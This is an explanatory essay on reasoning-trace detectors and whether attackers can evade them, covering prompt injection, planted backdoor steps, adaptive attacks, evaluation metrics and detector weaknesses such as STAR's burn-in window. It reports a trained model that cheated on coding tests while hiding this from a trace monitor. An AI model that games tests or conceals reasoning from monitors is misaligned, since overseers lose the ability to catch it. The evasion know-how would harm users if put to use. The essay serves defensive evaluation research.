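# Can an attacker hide from reasoning-trace detectors without weakening the attack?

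## What is a reasoning-trace detector, and what does an attacker want from it?

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Many current models write out their working before they answer a question or take an action. Researchers call this working the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. A trace-based detector uses the trace's wording or token probabilities to judge whether something is wrong. Developers use such detectors to watch for misconduct by the model and tampering by outsiders. For tampering, the question is whether the attacker could keep the trace looking normal and still get the result.

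A model is asked how many pencils a class has left if it starts with three boxes of twelve and gives four pencils away. The model writes that three times twelve is 36 and that 36 minus four is 32, then adds seven on a new line and answers 39. A teacher who saw only the 39 would know it was wrong but not why. With the trace, the teacher can see that the error is in the last line, since nothing in the question calls for adding seven. If somebody had slipped an instruction to add seven into the prompt (the text the model receives), that line would be the visible sign of it.

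*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons to expect traces to be informative. The first is necessity. A transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, can do only a limited number of computing steps in a row while producing a single token. To carry an intermediate result further, it has to write the result down and read it back, so on hard enough tasks some of the working must appear in the trace. The second is propensity, meaning that models tend to reason in writing even when they could manage without it. This tendency could change, but it has already been useful. The paper mentions models that followed a planted instruction and then wrote in the trace that they were transferring money because a website had told them to.

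Training can also make the trace more revealing than the answer. Developers usually reward a reasoning model for its final answer and not for its trace, so the trace may contain things that the model has learned to keep out of its answers, though this isn't guaranteed. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, point out that training shapes the trace to help produce a well-rewarded output, whereas a monitor uses it for a different purpose. The trace may therefore lack information that the monitor needs. A trace can also look harmless while the computation that matters happens in the model's activations, the internal numbers that never become text.

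### Three kinds of detector

The most direct kind of detector gives the trace to a second language model and asks for a verdict. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes one called *AlignmentCheck*, built by Meta to inspect the reasoning of agents, meaning models that act through tools such as a browser or an e-mail account. According to its documentation, the second model compares the agent's reasoning and actions with the user's stated goal and flags departures from it. Meta runs the surrounding framework in production, but Chennabasappa and colleagues described *AlignmentCheck* as experimental when they released it.

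*TraceGuard* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to check a finished trace step by step. The detector marks each step as supported or unsupported by the question and the earlier steps, and reports the first unsupported one. In the pencil sum, that would be the added seven.

Detecting harmful content in reasoning traces is a different task from detecting it in answers. In *Reasoning Shield*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran existing moderation tools on both. One tool, LlamaGuard-4, had an F1 score of 45.3% on answers from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 23.0% on traces from the same model. (F1 combines the share of harmful texts that a tool flags with the share of flagged texts that are harmful.) Traces are much longer than answers and contain digressions and contradictions, and a safe conclusion often led the tools to miss harmful material in the middle.

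Another kind of detector checks whether the reasoning and the answer agree. *Chain-of-Scrutiny* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2024) is based on the idea that a planted trigger gives the model a shortcut to the attacker's answer, with no real reasoning in between. The method keeps the model's original answer, shows the model a worked example of careful reasoning, has it redo the question, and raises an alarm if the new reasoning does not support the original answer. For example, new reasoning that ended at 32 pencils would contradict the original answer of 39. But if the new reasoning also includes the added seven, it agrees with the original answer, and the detector has much less evidence of an attack.

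Park, Park and colleagues (2026) make roughly this complaint in *STAR* and propose the third kind of detector, a statistic computed from token probabilities. STAR compares how probable the trace is with and without the prompt, because a line about adding seven is likely only if the prompt contains an instruction to do so. Such a detector needs the model's probabilities, which commercial providers mostly do not disclose in full, while the other two kinds can work from text alone.

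### Whose trace?

These detectors all examine reasoning written by the model under attack. Others read the incoming prompt and write their own trace. *RedVisor* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attaches a small removable component to a model. When the component is on, the model writes an analysis of the incoming documents that locates any planted instruction. The component is then switched off, and the same model answers the user with that analysis in view. *GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trains separate guard models on 127,000 examples to reason in writing before giving a verdict.

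Some detectors read the victim's reasoning trace, while others write a trace of their own, and the two kinds pose different problems for an attacker. To fool a detector that reads the victim's trace, the attacker has to influence text that the victim may also need in order to reach the wrong answer, so making that text look harmless may weaken the attack. When the detector writes its own trace, the attack doesn't depend on that text. Fooling this kind of detector may still weaken the attack, but for some other reason.

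### Three adversaries

The question of whether hiding an attack weakens it mainly concerns an outsider who controls only some of the text in the prompt. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates two ways of getting text in. An attacker with query access sends prompts to the model, while one with resource control edits a document or web page that the model will read later. The attacker can also be a dishonest intermediary, such as a prompt-writing service that adds a few lines to a customer's question before passing it on. Park and colleagues and the Chain-of-Scrutiny paper both raise this concern.

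Outside attackers differ in how much they know about the system. The RedVisor design assumes an attacker who has every parameter of the model and the defence. The main tests of TraceGuard assume one who can query the system repeatedly but cannot see inside the detector. A defence that stops an attacker with little knowledge may fail against one who knows more, so a result means little unless the reader knows which kind of attacker the experiment assumed.

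A different kind of adversary can alter the model's training and might slip bad examples into the training data or publish a doctored model for others to download. The model itself can also be the adversary, for instance if it has learned to cheat on its tasks and conceals the cheating. Korbak and colleagues name both human attackers and misaligned agents among those who may try to evade a monitor.

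Results about the outsider do not necessarily apply to these two. If a model works through hard problems in writing, an outsider has to work with that habit, whereas training can change it. Anwar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to pass the programming tests it could see while evading a monitor of its trace. They then picked a version that often cheated, meaning its code passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. The monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating. Because they chose that version for how well it concealed its cheating, the figure is evidence that training can produce such concealment, but not that it usually does.

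Evidence that a model has learned to hide does not show that an outsider could get the same concealment from an ordinary model with a clever prompt. Park and colleagues suspect that their statistic would also detect backdoors planted during training, but they tested only attacks in the prompt. Guo and colleagues cautiously treat every trace as untrusted, whether the problem comes from the prompt, the training or the model.

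### What the outsider does

An inference-time backdoor is an attack placed in the prompt rather than in the model's weights. It makes the model give a wrong answer chosen by the attacker when a trigger appears. ("Inference" means running a trained model.) In the main Chain-of-Scrutiny experiments, for example, a meaningless token in a multiple-choice question made the model answer C regardless of the question. The NIST glossary associates backdoors with poisoned training, and by its definitions an attack that is entirely in the prompt is closer to prompt injection.

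Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material a model reads, to make it serve the attacker instead of the user. David C's post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the application. The payload is the part of an attack that states what the attacker wants done, which in the CV is the request for approval. It does not include any words added to make the model obey. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *The Window Is in the Reasoning* that a defender can look for such an attack at two moments, when the planted text arrives and while the agent reasons about it.

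An adaptive attack is one that the attacker has changed based on how the defence works. For example, an applicant might learn that the recruiter's software blocks a certain phrase and reword the hidden line to avoid it. Tests without adaptive attacks mostly measure how well a detector works against attackers who don't know it exists.

### Keeping score

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted, whether or not anyone detects it. In the 2024 Chain-of-Scrutiny work, GPT-4 answered C to 2% of a set of exam questions whose right answer wasn't C. Adding the trigger raised that share to 100%, which is the attack success rate. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the measure is the same today.

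A detector can make two kinds of mistake: it can flag a harmless case, which is called a false positive, or it can miss an attack. For example, it produces a false positive if it mistakes a model's honest correction of its own slip for tampering. Recall is the share of attacks that the detector catches, so catching 180 out of 200 is a recall of 90%. Most detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a case is flagged. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless cases, so a recall figure is almost useless without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

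Researchers deal with this in two ways. One is to report recall at 5% false positives, which is the share of attacks caught when the threshold is set so that 5% of harmless cases are also flagged. Even 5% is a lenient limit, since a service with a million harmless requests a day would get 50,000 false alarms. The other is to report the AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless case. An AUROC of 0.9 means that the attack gets the higher score in nine out of ten such pairs on average. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. The AUROC is useful for comparing detectors because it doesn't depend on a threshold, but a detector with a high AUROC can still miss many attacks at the strict threshold a busy service needs.

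An attacker wants the same attempt to succeed and escape detection, but these measures score the two separately. The undetected-success rate is the share of all attempts that do both.

### Two expectations

Park and colleagues concluded from their experiments that STAR forces an "inevitable trade-off" on the attacker between stealth and effectiveness. This is plausible, because if the planted steps lead the model to the wrong answer, an attacker who disguises them well enough to evade the detector may also remove what made the attack work. In the pencil example, a trace that looked normal from start to finish would most likely end at 32.

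The opposing expectation is that a good enough attacker can evade the detector without weakening the attack. David C warns against relying on filters for known bad phrases, because there are endless ways to reword an attack so that it gets past the filter and still confuses the model, and the attacker needs only one. That warning concerns filters on incoming text, which the attacker writes directly. A trace is harder to control because the attacker can only steer what the victim model writes.

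Tests of one adaptive attack are weak evidence for "inevitable", and endless possible rewordings do not guarantee that any of them will get past a given detector. Both expectations could also be right, but about different tasks. A model may need to write out a wrong step to end a long calculation with a particular wrong number, while it can follow a planted instruction to forward an email with almost no written reasoning.

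## How can one tell whether hiding costs an attacker anything?

Suppose an attack works 90% of the time in its original form and 40% of the time once disguised. The drop of 50 percentage points is the evasion cost, meaning the fall in attack success when an attacker changes an attack to escape detection. The disguise can still help the attacker, who needs attempts that both succeed and escape detection. Such attempts can become more common even when fewer attempts succeed overall.

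The undetected-success rate is the share of attack attempts that succeed and escape detection. If *a* is the attack success rate and *r* is the share of successful attacks that the detector catches, the undetected-success rate is *a*(1 − *r*).

To continue the invented example, say the attacker makes 1,000 attempts with each attack. The original succeeds 900 times, and the detector catches 95% of those successes, leaving 45 undetected, or 4.5% of all attempts. The disguised attack succeeds only 400 times, but the detector catches just half of those successes, leaving 200 undetected, or 20% of all attempts. Disguising the attack more than halves its success rate but gives the attacker over four times as many undetected successes.

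### How much success can the attacker afford to lose?

Write *a*′ and *r*′ for the disguised attack. The attacker breaks even when *a*′(1 − *r*′) = *a*(1 − *r*), which rearranges to

*a*′/*a* = (1 − *r*)/(1 − *r*′).

The left side is the fraction of the attack's original success rate that remains after the disguise. The disguise helps the attacker overall whenever that fraction is larger than the right side. In the example, the right side is 0.05/0.5, or one tenth, so the disguised attack only has to work more than 9% of the time.

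If a detector caught nearly all of the original attack's successes, a disguised attack can lose much of its success rate and still leave the attacker better off, because so few successes went undetected before. If the detector had caught only 40% of the original successes and the disguise had reduced that to 20%, the attack would have to keep 0.6/0.8, or three quarters, of its success rate to get as many successes past the detector as before. A drop in success rate that makes disguise counterproductive against a mediocre detector can therefore matter little against an excellent one.

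The calculation changes if a detected attacker loses more than that one attempt. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), a study of attacks on classifiers offered as an online service, assumes that the provider cancels an account at the first detection. It therefore measures how hard an attack is by the number of detections before it succeeds. Failed attempts count too under this assumption, because the attacker also loses an account if one of them is detected.

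If the detector flags failed attempts as often as successful ones, the original attack loses an account on 95% of attempts and gets an undetected success on 4.5%, or about 21 accounts lost per undetected success. The disguised attack loses 2.5. It is therefore about eight times as productive per account, compared with about four times per attempt. The right side of the break-even condition is multiplied by *r*′/*r*, so the disguise is worthwhile if the disguised attack succeeds more than about 4.7% of the time. Even if the detector flagged every failed attempt, the disguised attack would lose only four accounts per undetected success.

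Losing an account may not hurt an attacker much. *Blacklight* (2020) assumes a persistent attacker who continues from a new account or address, and an attacker who plants text in a web page may have no account to lose. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) suggests counting each ban as lost time. Testers keep their accounts during the main evaluation, but the evaluators tell them when they would have been banned and add a time penalty. A separate team works out how large the penalty should be by trying to get around the identity checks on new accounts.

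### Scoring both aims together

Some researchers count an evasion as successful only if the attack still works. To test TraceGuard, which checks a trace step by step, Guo and colleagues had a language model repeatedly rewrite traces that the detector had caught, using up to 20 queries. A rewrite counted only if TraceGuard classified it as benign and it kept both the corrupted reasoning and the attacker's wrong answer. In the pencil sum, deleting the added seven would get the trace past the detector but would not count as a success.

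The score counts a detector as defeated if any of the 20 queries produces a valid evasion. This suits an attacker who can retry freely, but the result is always at least as high as the success rate for a single try. The rewriting model also edited the traces directly, which an outsider who controls only the prompt cannot do, so the test leaves out part of the difficulty such an attacker would face.

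*Snare* (2026) studies jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give harmful help its developers trained it to refuse. Its "attack success rate" counts only attempts that work and are not traceable, so multiplying that rate by 1 − *r* would subtract the detected attacks twice.

The joint aim can also guide the search for an attack. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, tested a jailbreak detector that reads a model's activations, not its trace. Their simulated attacker had full access to the model and the detector. It searched for prompts with a low value of

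(1 − λ) × attack loss + λ × evasion loss.

A loss is a number that a search minimizes. The attack loss is low when the model is likely to comply, and the evasion loss is low when the activations resemble those of harmless prompts. The weight λ sets how much the attacker cares about hiding in the combined loss, (1 − λ) × attack loss + λ × evasion loss. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) uses a simpler form, attack loss + λ × evasion loss. The two are equivalent once the weight is rescaled, because dividing the first by 1 − λ gives the second with a weight of λ/(1 − λ).

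Zhang and colleagues tried nine weights, and one version of their attack behaved similarly to the invented example. At a weight of 0.3, 64% of attempts succeeded and the detector caught everything. At 0.8, only 38% succeeded, but recall fell to 52%, and the paper reports an undetected-success rate of 18%. Anyone looking only at attack success would have concluded that the extra effort to hide had backfired.

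The detector still did better than four older ones. Attacks succeeded undetected at most 19% of the time in any of these tests, while adapted attacks on the older detectors averaged 60% on one model and 88% on another.

### Why one adapted attack is not enough

Each attack can be plotted as a point on a graph, with the share of its successes that escape detection on the horizontal axis and its success rate on the vertical axis. The undetected-success rate is the area of the rectangle between that point and the two axes. In the invented example, the original attack's rectangle is 0.9 high and 0.05 wide, with an area of 0.045, while the disguised attack's is 0.4 high and 0.5 wide, with an area of 0.2.

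A trade-off curve shows the highest success rate any attack can reach at each level of stealth. If the curve is flat, hiding does not weaken the attack. If it slopes down, the highest achievable success rate falls as stealth increases. A downward slope alone does not make the defence strong, though. Even the largest rectangle that fits under the curve must also be small, which means that no attack can be both very stealthy and very successful. The claim that a trade-off exists is therefore much weaker than the claim that an attacker cannot get much past the detector.

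One adapted attack gives one point, which may lie well below the curve. To trace the curve, an experimenter can vary the weight λ, or fix one aim and maximize the other, an approach that *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes for attacks that must also keep their changes to an image small. *TriScore* (2026), a study of image classifiers, shows how much the choice of weight can matter. It reports the share of images that the classifier got wrong and the detector missed, with the detector's threshold set at 5% false positives. The columns below show two of the four classifiers.

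| Weight on evasion | ResNet-50 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.0% | 16.3% |
| 0.25 | 96.0% | 98.9% |
| 0.5 | 95.3% | 99.3% |
| 1 | 70.7% | 97.4% |
| 2 | 26.2% | 31.0% |
| 4 | 24.2% | 21.6% |

On ResNet-50, adapting to the detector raises undetected success from 77% to 96% at a weight of 0.25 but cuts it to 26% at a weight of 2. An experimenter who tried only the higher weight would have reported the drop. Images are easier to adjust than text, since an attacker can change every pixel by a tiny amount. These percentages therefore probably don't carry over to language models, but testing a single weight would be a mistake there too.

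For their main comparison of detectors, Zhang and colleagues chose the weight that gave the highest attack success, not the highest undetected success. The choice made little difference for the attack they reported on their own detector (17% instead of a possible 18%), but the figures for ResNet-50 and Swin-T suggest that this was partly luck.

Any curve drawn from experiments is also only a lower bound on what attackers can do. A tested attack proves that its point on the curve is reachable, but failure to find a better attack may only mean that the search was poor.

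### Detecting an attack is not the same as detecting its success

In the formula *a*(1 − *r*), *r* is recall among successful attacks. Most papers report recall among all attacks, including those the model ignored, and the two values can differ greatly.

Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, compared five ways of detecting prompt injection from a model's internal state. They ran 2,000 attacks on each of two models, sorted them by whether the model had materially followed the injected instruction, and scored each group against the same 1,000 harmless prompts. On Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, PIShield and Attention Tracker had almost identical overall AUROCs (0.793 and 0.794). But PIShield was better at detecting failed attacks (0.898, versus 0.637 for successful ones), while Attention Tracker was better at detecting successful attacks (0.949, versus 0.691 for failed ones). The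 second model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, showed the same pattern.

Gupta and Tembey attribute the gap to the detectors responding to different things. PIShield was trained to distinguish prompts that contain an injection from prompts that don't. It can easily detect a blatant injection, but the model may also easily recognise and refuse one. Attention Tracker measures how far the model's attention has shifted from the user's instruction to the planted one, which is more closely related to whether the attack takes effect. The evidence covers only two fairly small models and one prompt format, and differences in wording or attack type could explain some of the gap. It is still enough to show that overall recall is not a reliable substitute for recall on successful attacks.

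Reasoning traces can have the same problem. If a recruiter's model finds a hidden line in a CV and writes that it will ignore the line, the trace contains an obvious sign of an attack that failed. A detector could achieve high recall by catching such cases while missing the CVs whose hidden lines worked.

The opposite error is also possible. *SpaNN* (2025), a study of adversarial patches in images, found that one detector's catch rate depended on how effective the attack was. With such a detector, a weakened attack may escape because it no longer has any effect, which lowers overall recall without benefiting the attacker.

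One can often conclude little without knowing which of the detected attempts succeeded. Suppose 40% of attempts succeed and the detector catches 50% of all attempts. The undetected-success rate is zero if the detector catches every success, and 40% if it catches only failures. In general, the rate lies between max(0, *a* − *R*) and min(*a*, 1 − *R*), where *a* is the share of attempts that succeed and *R* is recall over all attempts.

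Zhang and colleagues report an undetected-success rate of 18%, which is correct only if the detector caught successful and failed attacks equally often. Their recall evidently includes failed attacks, since they list 100% recall for several settings with a success rate of 0.00. With 38% success and 52% overall recall, the true undetected-success rate could be anything from zero to 38%.

*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) avoided the problem by matching each detector verdict to the attack's outcome. For one text filter, ProtectAI-v2, and one target model, 41% of the injections worked and the filter missed 64% of those, so 26% of all injections worked undetected. The filter missed 68% of all injections, and multiplying the success rate by that figure would have given 28%. The error is small in this case, but nobody could have known that without the matched records. *Breaking the Assumptions*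 (2026), an audit of jailbreak defences, likewise defines its detection rate over successful jailbreaks.

### Hidden, working, or both

An attacker's attempt to hide can get past the detector but break the attack, as when the pencil sum still comes out at 32. Counting such cases as evasions makes the detector look weaker than it is, because there was no working attack to catch.

An attack may also still work but remain visible. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reports something close to this for a jailbreak detector called RTV, against attackers who knew its design and threshold. Among 200 adapted prompts, every one that escaped detection also produced a jailbreak, but some that produced a jailbreak were detected. Hiding was the hard part, and the strongest attack had a success rate of only 7.0%. The same detector would look useless if a paper reported only how often the model complied.

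The outcome that matters to a defender is an attack that both succeeds and goes undetected. When Zhang and colleagues adapted their attack to evade an older detector, HiddenDetect, 90% of attempts on the model Vicuna-7B still succeeded, and the detector's recall was zero.

An attacker's attempt to adapt can also fail. In another version of the attack on the researchers' own detector, raising the weight on evasion to 0.3 reduced the attack's success rate to zero, and the detector still caught every attempt. This result is better evidence that the attack was badly designed than that the detector is good.

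### What a convincing test needs

The experimenter has to record success and detection for each attempt, testing the original and adapted attacks against the same model with the same alarm threshold. The experimenter should set that threshold using harmless material like what the detector will process in use. Biswas set ProtectAI-v2 to flag 1% of ordinary harmless prompts, and at that setting it flagged 40% of harmless emails and tables. Few operators would tolerate that many false alarms, so recall at such a threshold is little evidence of how many attacks a usable system would catch.

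An attack should count as successful only if it caused the outcome. A model sometimes gives the attacker's answer by accident, so the experimenter should also run the test without the attack and subtract that baseline.

The attacker in the test should try to maximise undetected success, using a range of weights and several kinds of disguise. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) recommends reporting the share of cases in which at least one variant works, because different variants often succeed on different cases. The same share can be calculated for undetected successes, and this is the relevant measure if the attacker can try again.

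A fall in success should also be compared with the effect of rewording alone, because almost any change to a carefully tuned attack might weaken it. If rewording the attack to the same extent without trying to hide it lowers success just as much, the need to evade the detector did not cause the loss.

*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) counts an attack as successful if the detector notices it only after the harm is done. By the same logic, a trace-based detector should get no credit for stopping an attack if it raises the alarm after the agent has, for example, sent money, though the alarm may help with the clean-up.

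Finally, the sample has to be large enough for the number of attempts an attacker will get. If none of 200 test attempts succeeds undetected, the true rate could still be about 1.5%. At that rate, an attacker with 1,000 attempts could expect about 15 undetected successes.

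## How does a detector find a planted reasoning step that reads naturally?

In the pencil sum, the line that adds seven to 32 and gets 39 is good English and correct arithmetic, so it would pass a check on either. STAR (State-Transition Amplification Ratio), which Park and colleagues published in January 2026, is designed to catch such lines by finding stretches of the trace that are much more probable with the attacker's prompt than without it. For the attack to work, the model must write the planted step reliably, so the step has to be very probable when the prompt is present. The step must also lead to a wrong answer, which usually makes it improbable when the prompt is absent.

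### From probabilities to an alarm

The model first writes its trace and answer as usual. In doing so it computes a probability for every token it writes, and the detector keeps these values. The detector then removes the prompt and runs the model once over the finished trace, to find how probable each token is given only the trace before it. If *q* is a token's probability with the prompt and *p* is its probability without it, the evidence from that token is

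*s* = log *q* − log *p*.

With natural logarithms, *s* is 0 when the prompt makes no difference and 5 when the prompt makes the token about 148 times as probable.

"Without the prompt" means without any input, including the user's question. The defender therefore doesn't need to know which part of the prompt is suspicious, or to have a clean copy for comparison. But honest reasoning depends on the prompt too. Without the question, a model is unlikely to mention pencils, so the word gets a high *s* the first time it appears, even in an honest trace. Later tokens mostly score lower, because the trace itself makes them predictable. For example, 36 is likely after "three times twelve is", with or without the question.

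STAR therefore has to ignore isolated high scores. It uses CUSUM, a method from industrial quality control that dates from 1954 and detects lasting shifts in a measurement. The detector goes through the trace token by token and updates a running sum,

*g* = max(0, previous *g* + *s* − *k*).

It raises the alarm when *g* exceeds a threshold. Park and colleagues set *k* to 2.0 and the threshold to 8.5. Subtracting 2.0 each time means a token raises the sum only if the prompt made it more than about 7.4 times as probable. Without the floor at zero, a long harmless stretch could push the sum so far down that a later planted step would not bring it back up.

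In the following invented case, four tokens in a row belong to a planted step and *g* starts at zero.

| Token | Times as probable with the prompt | *s* | *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 55 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 90 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 33 | 3.5 | 9.0 |

The sum passes 8.5 at the fourth token, and the detector raises the alarm. None of the four tokens would have been enough alone. When the sum is at zero, a single token can set off the alarm only if *s* is above 10.5, meaning the prompt made that token more than 36,000 times as probable. In an honest stretch where *s* is 1.0, 3.0 and 0.5, *g* would be 0, 1.0 and 0.

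STAR keeps *g* at zero for a burn-in period covering the first 10 tokens of a trace. The model has almost no text to go on at that point, so its probabilities without the prompt are unstable and even a harmless opening can look very improbable. When Park and colleagues removed the burn-in, the AUROC for one model on a letter puzzle fell from 0.9998 to 0.07. An AUROC that low is far worse than guessing and means the detector nearly always scored the harmless trace as more suspicious than the attacked one. The burn-in also gives an attacker a reason to move the planted reasoning to the start of the trace, and the researchers tested such an attack separately.

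The running sum also mattered. When the detector judged single tokens by *s* alone, for the same model, recall at 5% false positives fell from 100% to 0.6% on common-sense questions but stayed at 100% on the letter puzzle.

### Results against attackers who did not adapt

Park and colleagues tested four open models: Llama3 8B, Qwen3 8B, Qwen3 32B and Llama3.3 70B. The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters. The questions came from five datasets. GSM8K and ASDiv contain maths word problems, CSQA has multiple-choice questions about common sense, and StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that require several facts. In Letter, the model joins the last letters of some words.

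Two of the three attacks come from *BadChain* (Xiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024). Both put doctored worked examples in the prompt that teach the model to insert an extra reasoning step whenever a trigger appears. The trigger is a string of characters in one attack and a phrase of rare words in the other. Xiang and colleagues reported a higher average success rate on GPT-4 (97%) than on Llama2 (77%), which is weaker at reasoning. The third attack, from *Instruction Backdoor Attacks Against Customized LLMs* (2024), hides a rule in the standing instructions of a customised model. All three changed the right answer in a fixed way, for example by moving to the next option in a list.

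The researchers ran 500 attempts with each attack. On the two 8B models, STAR's AUROC was at least 0.988 in all 30 combinations of model, question set and attack. The table below gives STAR's recall at a 5% false positive rate for whichever of the three attacks it detected least often.

| Model | GSM8K | ASDiv | CSQA | StrategyQA | Letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3 8B | 100% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
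| Qwen3 8B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3 32B | 97% | 92% | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| Llama3.3 70B | 82% | 53% | 75% | 98% | 41% |

Recall was above 95% in 51 of the 60 combinations. These figures seem to cover only attacks that worked, since Park and colleagues treat detection as unmeasurable where an attack never succeeded. If so, they are the recall figures needed to calculate how many successful attacks go undetected.

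The results for the 70B model don't support the paper's conclusion that STAR performs well regardless of model size. Size isn't the only problem, because with Ministral 8B, a fifth model that appears only in an appendix, STAR's recall was 100% on CSQA and StrategyQA but 23% on GSM8K and 16% on ASDiv.

For the 70B model, recall is safer to rely on than AUROC because some of the published AUROCs cannot be right. For one attack on StrategyQA, the paper reports an AUROC of 0.83 and 99% recall at a 5% false positive rate, but that recall at that false positive rate implies an AUROC of at least 0.94. The paper also reports two F1 scores for the same test of Qwen3 32B on CSQA, 0.42 in the text and 0.96 in the table.

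Some of the good results disappear at a stricter limit of 1% false positives. Recall for Qwen3 32B on ASDiv fell from 92–98%, depending on the attack, to 9–13%, so a few harmless traces must have scored higher than most of the attacks. But on GSM8K, STAR still caught every successful attack on Llama3 8B.

The threshold of 8.5 doesn't suit every case either. For the third attack on Qwen3 8B with GSM8K questions, a threshold chosen to give 5% false positives caught every instance, while 8.5 gave an F1 score of only 0.61. Park and colleagues suggest recalibrating the threshold, which an operator could do using harmless traces from the same model. The detector needed no such adjustment for sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. The average AUROC stayed above 0.98 as the temperature varied from 0.2 to 1.4.

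### The planted step or the trigger?

Some of STAR's success may come from the triggers. In the BadChain attacks, the doctored examples usually repeat the trigger inside the reasoning, so the model tends to write it there too. A meaningless string of characters is extremely unlikely without the prompt, whatever reasoning follows it.

Park and colleagues plotted the running sum for Llama3 8B and found that it rose sharply at the trigger and peaked during the planted reasoning. They take this as evidence that STAR can detect faulty reasoning independently of the trigger. But a running sum that has just jumped will stay high for a while anyway, and the paper includes no test that leaves out the trigger tokens.

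The third attack comes closest to such a test, because its rule for maths questions doesn't tell the model to write the trigger. STAR caught at least 99% of these attacks on the two 8B models. On Qwen3 32B, it caught 97% on GSM8K and 92% on ASDiv, but on Llama3.3 70B it caught only 82% and 53%. So the planted step alone seems to be enough for detection on the smaller models. The trigger may have helped STAR detect other attacks on the largest model, although recall there also fell to 70% for one attack that does repeat the trigger.

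### Two rival detectors

*ONION* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2020) also looks for improbable text, but it judges each word by how well it fits its neighbours. It removes one word at a time and measures how far the sentence's perplexity (how poorly a language model predicts the text) falls. In a film review, removing one meaningless trigger lowered the perplexity by 149. Ordinary words can stand out too, and removing "soccer" from a harmless review lowered it by 87.

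Qi and colleagues designed ONION to remove trigger words from the inputs of small classifiers, and they acknowledge that it struggles with triggers that fit their context. A planted line of arithmetic usually fits its context well. In the STAR experiments, ONION's recall at 5% false positives was below 10% in three quarters of the combinations, so outperforming it is weak evidence that STAR is good.

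Chain-of-Scrutiny, which checks whether the reasoning supports the original answer, is a more serious rival. Using it with GPT-4, Li and colleagues caught 95% of attacks on a set of science questions and wrongly flagged 3% of harmless inputs. On arithmetic questions, they caught 91% of attacks but wrongly flagged 57% of harmless inputs. They attribute most of these false alarms to the models' weakness at maths, since a model that makes a different mistake each time looks inconsistent even when nobody has attacked it. A model that is better at arithmetic should produce fewer false alarms.

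In Park and colleagues' tests, Chain-of-Scrutiny caught at least 96% of attacks on maths questions in 11 of the 12 combinations on the 8B models. On StrategyQA it caught only 2% to 17%. It improved with model size, and on Llama3.3 70B it matched or beat STAR for every attack on GSM8K, ASDiv and CSQA.

The comparison isn't quite fair to Chain-of-Scrutiny. The original method gives a yes-or-no verdict, but Park and colleagues needed a score, so they had the model rate its confidence. The method's recall at a strict threshold therefore depends partly on how well the model can rate its own confidence.

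STAR's clearer advantage is that it takes less time and computation. The detector already has the probabilities with the prompt, and a model can score a finished text in a single pass but needs a separate pass for each token it writes. For Llama3 8B on GSM8K, STAR took 0.21 seconds, Chain-of-Scrutiny 1.15 and ONION 8.95. The paper's headline claim of 42 times greater efficiency is a comparison with ONION. STAR was about five and a half times as fast as Chain-of-Scrutiny and used roughly half the computation. Even on the 70B model, it took less than half a second.

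The computing figures also suggest that the traces were short. A model with 8 billion parameters performs about 16 billion operations per token, so the 3.05 trillion operations that STAR used on GSM8K correspond to about 190 tokens. Current reasoning models often write thousands of tokens. The running sum has more chances to cross the threshold by accident in a longer trace, so the false positive rates may not apply to them.

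### Who can use it, and on what?

Running STAR on a commercial model requires the probability of every token in the trace and a way to score the same trace without the prompt. Users in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* report that the company has not offered token probabilities for its reasoning models since the first, o1-preview.

Park and colleagues suggest that users could rely on services that list only the few most probable tokens at each position. But a planted token would usually be too improbable without the prompt to appear in the list. The user would then know only that *p* was below the lowest probability listed, which gives only a minimum for *s*. In practice, the model's provider or someone running an open model is in the best position to use STAR.

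STAR may work less well on backdoors planted during training, because it would have to run the same backdoored model again to get the probabilities without the prompt. If training has made the model produce the planted step routinely, the model may assign that step a high probability as soon as the trace starts leading to it, even without the prompt.

Some indirect evidence comes from models that reason about images. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models*, compared several detectors on four attacks planted in training. One simple detector replaces the image with a black frame and takes the largest resulting change in next-token probabilities across the trace. On one question set, its AUROC was 0.97 and 0.99 for two of the attacks but 0.53 and 0.58 for the other two, which is close to guessing. STAR removes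 the whole prompt and adds up evidence over many tokens, so it might do better.

Park and colleagues also did not test agents or requests for harmful help. All five of their question sets have short answers that are either right or wrong. An agent's honest trace is likely to contain names, amounts and file paths copied from the prompt, and most of these would be very improbable without that prompt. STAR might therefore raise many more false alarms on agents than on maths problems.

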